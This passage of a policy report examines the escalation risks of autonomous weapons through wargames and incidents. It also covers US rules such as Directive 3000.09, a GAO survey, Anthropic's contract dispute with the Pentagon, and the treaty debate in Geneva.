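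The usual analogy for automated escalation is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. US market regulators traced the fall to an investment fund's automated program, which sold $4.1 billion of futures (contracts whose value follows share prices) when investors were already nervous. High-frequency trading programs then bought and resold these contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, after which futures prices began to recover.

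No program had to malfunction for this to happen, because programs that each followed their own rules could still react to one another in ways that produced a result none of their developers wanted. Automated weapons from two countries could interact the same way, and their developers could not test them together beforehand because neither side would show the other its software.

Fighting with physical weapons would usually leave more time to intervene than automated trading does. Trading programs react within thousandths of a second, but a drone may need minutes to reach its target, and each side has a limited supply of munitions. The analogy therefore fits cyberattacks, jamming and close-range defences better than drones crossing a front. However, escalation in war would be harder to reverse or stop. Deaths cannot be undone the way the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made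 at absurd prices that day, and warring states have no shared exchange that can pause both sides at once.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical exchange of this kind that kills almost everyone. Governments write red lines into the software of their drone fleets to look tough, and each automatic counterattack crosses a deeper red line on the other side. Leaders find it hard to reverse the policy, partly because doing so looks weak. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, and the scenario shows how a political decision could turn a limited clash into a general war. It is not evidence of how likely that is, since *r* would have to stay high through every stage of the war.

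### Weapons that nobody can call back

A ceasefire order can stop an attack only if it reaches the person or weapon carrying out the attack. A pilot with a working link can turn away as soon as the order arrives, but a drone launched without a link just before the order may still strike minutes later. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after firing. Klare notes that Israel's radar-seeking Harpy can loiter for several hours. If nobody could contact such a weapon, it might destroy a radar hours after both governments had agreed to stop.

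Russia's Status-6, a planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, is an extreme case. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) explains that it would need considerable autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. At its estimated speed of 100 km/h, it would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 km. In that time, surviving leaders on both sides could agree to end the war and still be unable to reach the drone.

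A drone's instructions for losing contact with its controllers can raise the risk of escalation. Klare mentions drones under orders to fire at their own discretion if this happens. An opponent might jam such a drone because jamming seems less provocative than shooting it down, and the jamming would then set off the attack. Human-controlled weapons mostly avoid this problem, except after last-stage guidance has locked on.

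### Unclear signals and RAND's 2020 wargame

In a crisis, governments also communicate through what their forces do, for example by moving ships closer or holding fire. Laird expects automated weapons to misread such signals. If one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking harder. A human commander can misread a lull too, but may know that diplomats are meeting.

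Agreed rules of behaviour could make intentions clearer, but existing rules fit uncrewed vehicles poorly. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, found that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense.

RAND explored these problems in a wargame, which it described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game imagined a conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of automated systems. In December 2020 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves:

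- The United States and Japan held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully automatic mode. China only watched.
- On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
- China began unrestricted submarine operations. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
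- The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the conflict.
- China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. The US players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves are clearer evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. Software that advised commanders proposed the blockade that confused the Americans, and a force could use such software even if people chose every target. China may have considered attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft low-risk, but its opponents responded by killing a submarine crew.

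Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. The automatic mode at the Senkakus was probably meant to do this, but an opponent cannot see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it. An automatic response can deter an attack if the opponent believes in it, because nobody can back out at the last moment. But an automatic response also prevents leaders from choosing to ignore a minor or accidental breach.

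According to the Foundation, RAND considers escalation less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the US and Japanese side, and much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. This favours remotely controlled vehicles over fully automated ones, though the restraint of the United States and Japan left the initiative to China. But this was one game whose outcome depended on its players, so it is weak support for a general rule, and RAND calls the report exploratory.

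### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences.

He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario given to four teams, the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three teams had the same scenario, except that the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four was lost with it.

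None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force, and one officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three other teams recommended strikes, and their participants spoke with more emotion. One colonel said, "The gloves are off." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the probability that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three non-drone teams would be 1 in 35.

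Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. This suggests that deaths do not fully explain the difference.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that a state that shows restraint after losing one drone could respond more strongly to repeated attacks, especially if it has few drones. One of his teams planned to send fighter jets to escort future drone flights, which would put pilots within range of the same missiles. All his participants were advising a military commander, whereas a president has to consider voters.

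On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a remotely piloted surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody had been aboard. He cancelled air strikes on Iran, which he said would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed US aircraft flying nearby.

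The World (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. That was probably the main reason, but Trump said he called off the strikes minutes before they were due, and he also cited the number of Iranians they would have killed. A different president might have let them go ahead. Iran may also have fired because it expected a muted response to the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame in which this expectation made players more willing to shoot drones down.

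Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. The Pardee School's report on a talk about the book, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes the increase in frequency as a moral hazard, because leaders are more willing to use force when their own people are not in danger.

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could raise or lower the risk of a wider conflict, depending on how many more aircraft are lost and how much less likely each loss is to cause escalation. Suppose a state would lose ten crewed aircraft over a decade, each with a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance of at least one wider conflict is then about 65%. If the state flies drones instead and loses 30, each with a 2% chance, the overall chance is about 45%. With these probabilities, drones would make a wider conflict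 more likely only if the state lost more than about five times as many aircraft. Nobody knows the real figures, but they could differ greatly between a state that replaces its patrol aircraft with drones and one that uses drones for missions it would never have risked with a crew.

None of this favours full automation over human control. The Global Hawk and the Predator both had remote pilots, so a state can send a vehicle without a crew and still have a person choose every target. Full automation may even worsen the moral hazard, because a state that needs fewer operators can send more vehicles.

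The restraint also depends on which side suffers the loss. An automated weapon that mistakenly sinks a patrol boat puts nobody on its own side at risk, but it may kill everyone on the boat. The country deciding whether to retaliate would then be in the same position as the teams that lost a crew.

### Experiments on an automated weapon's mistake

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a US–China wargame that included a mistake of this kind. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first decided whether to let a new AI weapon on an American carrier group fire automatically, use it only for targeting, or forbid its use. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training. In the second part, the president had used the weapon regardless of the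 team's advice, and a misfire had killed members of China's maritime militia.

Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. The result for accuracy is worrying because it suggests that leaders might not restrict a less reliable weapon more tightly, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The teams' responses to the accident depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or a return to the status quo. Teams that had chosen aggressive measures before the accident had an estimated 94% chance of choosing aggressive ones afterwards, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen calming measures.

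The teams represented the country whose weapon had misfired, so the experiment does not show how the victims' government would have reacted. Because every team faced the same automated misfire, the researchers also could not tell whether a human gunner's mistake would have led to different decisions.

More recent work has not filled this gap. The Pardee School account of Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book makes the same distinction between drone and crewed losses as his earlier article. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes research on language models as strategic decision-makers by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution and worked on the Taiwan Strait game. Those games are about advice to leaders, and the results do not apply directly to a weapon that matches objects to a target profile. Keating (2026), in *How AI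 could make wars go nuclear*, joined a team in a simulated conflict and links the team's decisions to US plans for defending Taiwan with large fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones.

No published experiment appears to compare the two arrangements directly. Researchers could do so by giving victims' governments identical accounts of a deadly mistake and varying only whether a person or software chose the target. Some governments might forgive a software error more readily because nobody intended the attack, while others might suspect the attacker of blaming a malfunction to excuse a deliberate strike.

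### Defences that buy time

Automation can reduce the pressure on leaders to escalate when it protects people from an incoming attack. A Houthi missile came within a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's close-in gun destroyed it without killing anyone. If the missile had hit the ship, American deaths would have strengthened demands for a larger response. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers the escalation risk relatively low for automatic air defences that a person can override, though it warns that they could mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat.

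Automatic retaliation can also give leaders time, but at a much greater risk. Horowitz describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that, by most accounts, would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the launch order by rocket. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it reduced the pressure to act on an uncertain warning, because leaders knew that retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. But an error in such a system could start the nuclear war it was meant to deter, which is far worse than the serious incident a close-in gun can cause by firing at a false target near a warship.

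Even a defensive system can look threatening to an opponent. Laird argues that Russia is likely to see American missile defences as a shield behind which the United States could attack Russian nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A defence around one ship or base gives little reason for this fear, but one that covers a whole country could weaken the opponent's ability to retaliate and so make its leaders feel they have less time to decide.

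## Rules and operating limits on automated attack

A commander who launches a fully automated weapon does not choose each target, but can still limit what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Armed forces can adopt such limits themselves, and a treaty could bind many states to them.

### Six limits and their costs

| Limit | Risk it mainly reduces | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
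| Target type | Attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering | The weapon ignores lawful targets outside the list |
| Area | Encounters with civilians whom the commander did not expect | A target that has moved away escapes |
| Duration | Strikes based on facts that have changed since launch | The enemy can hide until the time runs out |
| Number of attacks | One software fault causing many wrongful strikes | The weapon may be unable to answer a mass attack |
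| Recall | Strikes after someone notices a mistake or agrees to a ceasefire | The weapon needs a link, which an enemy can jam or locate |
| Testing | Error rates that nobody knows | The weapon arrives later, and the enemy may have changed tactics |

Restricting the target type can protect civilians the most, because it can remove the hardest judgments. A weapon that attacks only military radars never has to distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a fighter. But much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of infantry and ordinary vehicles, and an army that accepted this restriction could not use automated weapons against them.

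A smaller search area means fewer chances for a false alarm. At the 2% false-alarm rate in the earlier road example, a drone that passes 20 civilian vehicles instead of 100 has a 33% chance of at least one false match instead of 87%. But a smaller area also makes the drone more likely to miss its target, especially if the target is moving. A lorry at 30 km/h travels 5 km in ten minutes, so a search area one kilometre across, centred on where the lorry was seen ten minutes earlier, may contain only civilians. An area limit also works only if the drone can determine its position, and both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation.

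Time limits work in a similar way. If there is a 5% chance in any ten minutes that civilians will enter an area that was empty at launch, the chance that they arrive while the weapon is active is 5% for a ten-minute flight and 46% for a two-hour one. However, much of a radar-seeking weapon's value comes from a long flight. The radar's crew may keep the radar off for as long as the weapon circles overhead, which helps the attacker even if the weapon never strikes.

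A cap on the number of attacks matters most when many weapons run the same program. If an army has 50 drones with the same hidden fault, it can send five and keep the other 45 on the ground while it checks what the five hit. But the rest of an enemy column will scatter in the meantime. A low cap would make no sense for a ship's close-in gun, which may face ten missiles within a minute.

Designers of a recallable weapon have to decide what it does when its communications link fails. If it aborts its attack, any jammer can defeat it, but if it continues, nobody can stop it until the jamming ends. Armies want automated drones largely because links fail, so a rule that drones must always be recallable would remove much of their value.

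Testing takes time and many varied examples. To show with 95% confidence that software flags fewer than 0.2% of civilian vehicles as targets, testers must run it on about 1,500 different civilian vehicles, in conditions like those the weapon will meet, with no false alarms. A substantial change to the software requires new tests. If testing takes two months and the enemy changes its decoys every month, the software will face decoys that nobody has tested it against.

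### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate", so commanders and operators may exercise that judgment at launch rather than before each strike.

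Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an explainer written before the 2023 revision, notes that Pentagon policy never used that phrase and did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase or ban the weapons either, and it sets out how a service can get permission for a weapon that attacks without further human input.

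Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

At the first review, which covers the design and the plans, the officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must also confirm that operators understand the weapon's limits, that somebody will monitor changes in its data and surroundings, and that developers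 can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or request further input from an operator. If it has no communications link, it must break off. The directive does not limit how long an attack may last, how large an area it may cover, or how many attacks a weapon may make. It also does not forbid automated attacks on people, but these never qualify for the exemptions from senior review, because the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects.

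The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the separate testing requirements still apply. The directive does not define urgency or specify when a waiver expires.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well it works. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process, so the public cannot tell whether any have been rejected.

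Review also delays protection for soldiers who need it now. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Under the order, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. This is reasonable for a base under drone attack, but anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which makes approval easier than rejection.

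### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The defense secretary must review the directive every year after that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described US policy in March. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's Bloomberg report. That doctrine says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-supported decisions but does not provide them.

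Trump's memorandum leaves the Pentagon considerable freedom over the content. It calls for adopting AI faster, reducing unnecessary barriers and keeping commanders responsible. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do this while a drone without a communications link is in flight. The Pentagon could still argue that it meets the requirement by checking results afterwards and correcting the software before the next launch, but this would not protect people from the first drone's errors.

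Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that the Pentagon would field autonomous weapons too quickly. He asked how the new directive would prevent them from attacking US troops, and requested answers by 26 June. He argued that an incident could lead allies to restrict US access to bases or airspace, and that an adversary might cause one by manipulating a system fielded in haste. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 shows that the danger to friendly forces is real, though the Patriot entered service long before the 90-day deadline.

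Analysts also disagree about how far the definitions need to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Under the present definition, such software could pick a target and send its coordinates to a drone that only flies there, and a reviewer who examined the drone alone would not see that the attack was autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

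Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field such systems faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. It may therefore buy large numbers of uncrewed systems before the public knows which rules apply to them.

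### The GAO's survey of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how Pentagon teams apply existing guidance. On 14 October 2026, it published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

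- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, but Directive 3000.09 also makes monitoring a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. If any of the three uncertain officials works on such a weapon, someone will have to resolve that uncertainty before the weapon enters service.

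A careful team should find some risks, so it is not bad news in itself that six teams did. The four that reported none may have safer projects or may not have looked as hard.

The survey is too small to describe all of the Pentagon's AI projects, which number more than 300. Even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The answers were also self-reported, and some projects were at an early stage.

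The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were occupied in February 2026. These figures do not depend on the sample. The GAO considered further hiring unlikely and recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly who oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had made neither change by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment."

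### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. According to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude. The company sued after Hegseth also moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation intended to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

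In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered a parallel case. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, although he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. They also worry that a supplier able to switch off software during an operation could put troops in danger.

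Refusing to sell a system for a certain purpose differs from disabling one already in use, though, because a refusal before the contract leaves the military time to find another supplier. The June memorandum most clearly targets disabling. It requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, degrade it, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible because a contractual ban on certain uses could count as preventing use, but the memorandum does not state this explicitly.

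Anthropic's refusal has little bearing on small attack drones. Large language models usually run in data centres, so a drone that relied on one would need a communications link, and the drones that most need automation are those without a link. They carry smaller recognition programs, which an army can get elsewhere. The refusal matters more for software that selects targets for many weapons at once. Whether such software is part of a "fully autonomous weapon" depends on the definition, so the company and the Pentagon could agree to the same wording and still disagree about what it forbids.

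### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants governments to set limits on autonomous weapons by treaty. It proposes bans on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states restrict all other autonomous weapons. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. States would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapons off in time.

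A ship's close-in gun could remain legal under these rules if it fired only at missiles and a crew member could stop it. The ten drones that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut would be illegal because they targeted people. Such a weapon could still be approved under the US directive.

The ban on targeting people would deal with the difficulty of recognising surrender or injury. It would not protect every soldier, since a weapon that attacks tanks also kills the crews. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because the same software can be predictable in surroundings like those it was tested in and unpredictable elsewhere. States would therefore need to judge the weapon together with its intended use.

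### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums still used no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In September, states agreed on basic elements for a definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*.

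Earlier drafts from the expert group described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If states agreed on a description like this, it would be harder for a government to avoid rules by claiming that only science-fiction machines are autonomous. States would still have to decide which weapons to prohibit.

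The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its members instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The result in 2028 could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary commitments.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among the opponents. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for an instrument the month before. Unlike the General Assembly, which votes by majority, the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate that most members want.

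Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator. All three descriptions are defensible, because the experts must now draft something, but no state has promised to be bound by it.

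Supporters of a treaty argue that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and that general legal duties are too vague to restrain such machines. Existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how large an area a commander can judge in advance or how long that judgment remains good. One state could settle on ten minutes and another on ten hours, and both could claim to comply. Supporters also expect a treaty to discourage states that never join, as they believe the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did.

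The United States has argued under several administrations that existing law is sufficient and that a ban could block weapons that would harm fewer civilians. It has preferred voluntary standards and national reviews. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to apply it through its own procedures. It says new rules should not obstruct legitimate defence or civilian technology.

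The accuracy argument has some force for automated defences and radar-seeking weapons, but it is a better case for exempting those weapons from a treaty than for having no treaty. The more serious objection is that a treaty could give an advantage to states that cheat or stay out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the mine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in a forum that does not require consensus, as was done for mines, but the states with the most automated weapons might ignore it.

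### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship, but a drone that needs a person to choose its target may be physically identical to one that does not. The difference may be a program or a single setting. Watching an attack from the ground also reveals little about whether a person or the drone chose the target, because the drone dives at a lorry in the same way in either case.

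Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and secretly installs prohibited software on 5% of them. Inspectors who examined the software on 60 drones chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But if the state could replace the prohibited software before the inspectors arrived, they would find nothing, however many drones they examined, and the state could reinstall it as soon as they left.

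The ability to change software quickly also has a legitimate purpose. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show that they can reprogram an autonomous weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If that ability were removed to help inspectors, known faults would stay in service longer.

Governments have good reason to refuse inspection, because a weapon's code and target profiles could show an enemy how to hide from it or deceive it. Inspectors could avoid reading the code by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the installed program with that of an approved version. However, someone they trust would first have to establish what the approved version does, and the state could still change the program later.

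Wreckage can provide some evidence of who or what chose the target. It may lack a receiver or, as in Zaporizhzhia, contain code that specified what to attack, but neither finding is proof. A treaty could require states to keep mission files and flight records and to produce them after a credible complaint. This would not prevent a secret programme, and a state could forge its records, but the forgery would have to match the wreckage, video and witness accounts.

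States have accepted weapons bans they could not fully verify, such as the treaties on biological weapons and blinding lasers, which have no inspection system. But states are more tempted to violate a ban secretly when they can prepare the violation with a software update and gain an immediate battlefield advantage. A ban on weapons designed to hunt people may be easier to enforce than a general requirement for human control, because repeated attacks on individual soldiers by drones with no receiver for an operator's commands would be hard to explain as anything but a violation.

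### Public support in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States about six military uses of AI. The six were a lethal and a non-lethal use at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, AI only supports a decision; at the middle level, a person remains in the loop; and at the highest, the system acts on its own.

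Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the six uses in every country, though this ranking doesn't show that a majority opposed it everywhere. Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as conditionally permissive and most uneasy about machines that kill without human control.

People who thought AI was generally beneficial were the most likely to support its military use, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly affected views of fully autonomous lethal force. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may consider military AI dangerous but strategically necessary, perhaps because rivals will have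 it too.

These are correlations, so they don't show that making people more optimistic about AI would change their views of weapons. Respondents may also have had different weapons in mind. Someone who opposes a drone that hunts soldiers might accept an automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles, but the question about fully autonomous lethal force could cover both.

The survey took place in January 2026, before the Anthropic dispute became prominent and before the war with Iran and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, so opinions may have changed. The results still suggest that a treaty limited to fully automated killing would meet less public resistance than one that restricted automated sensing or software that advises a human operator.
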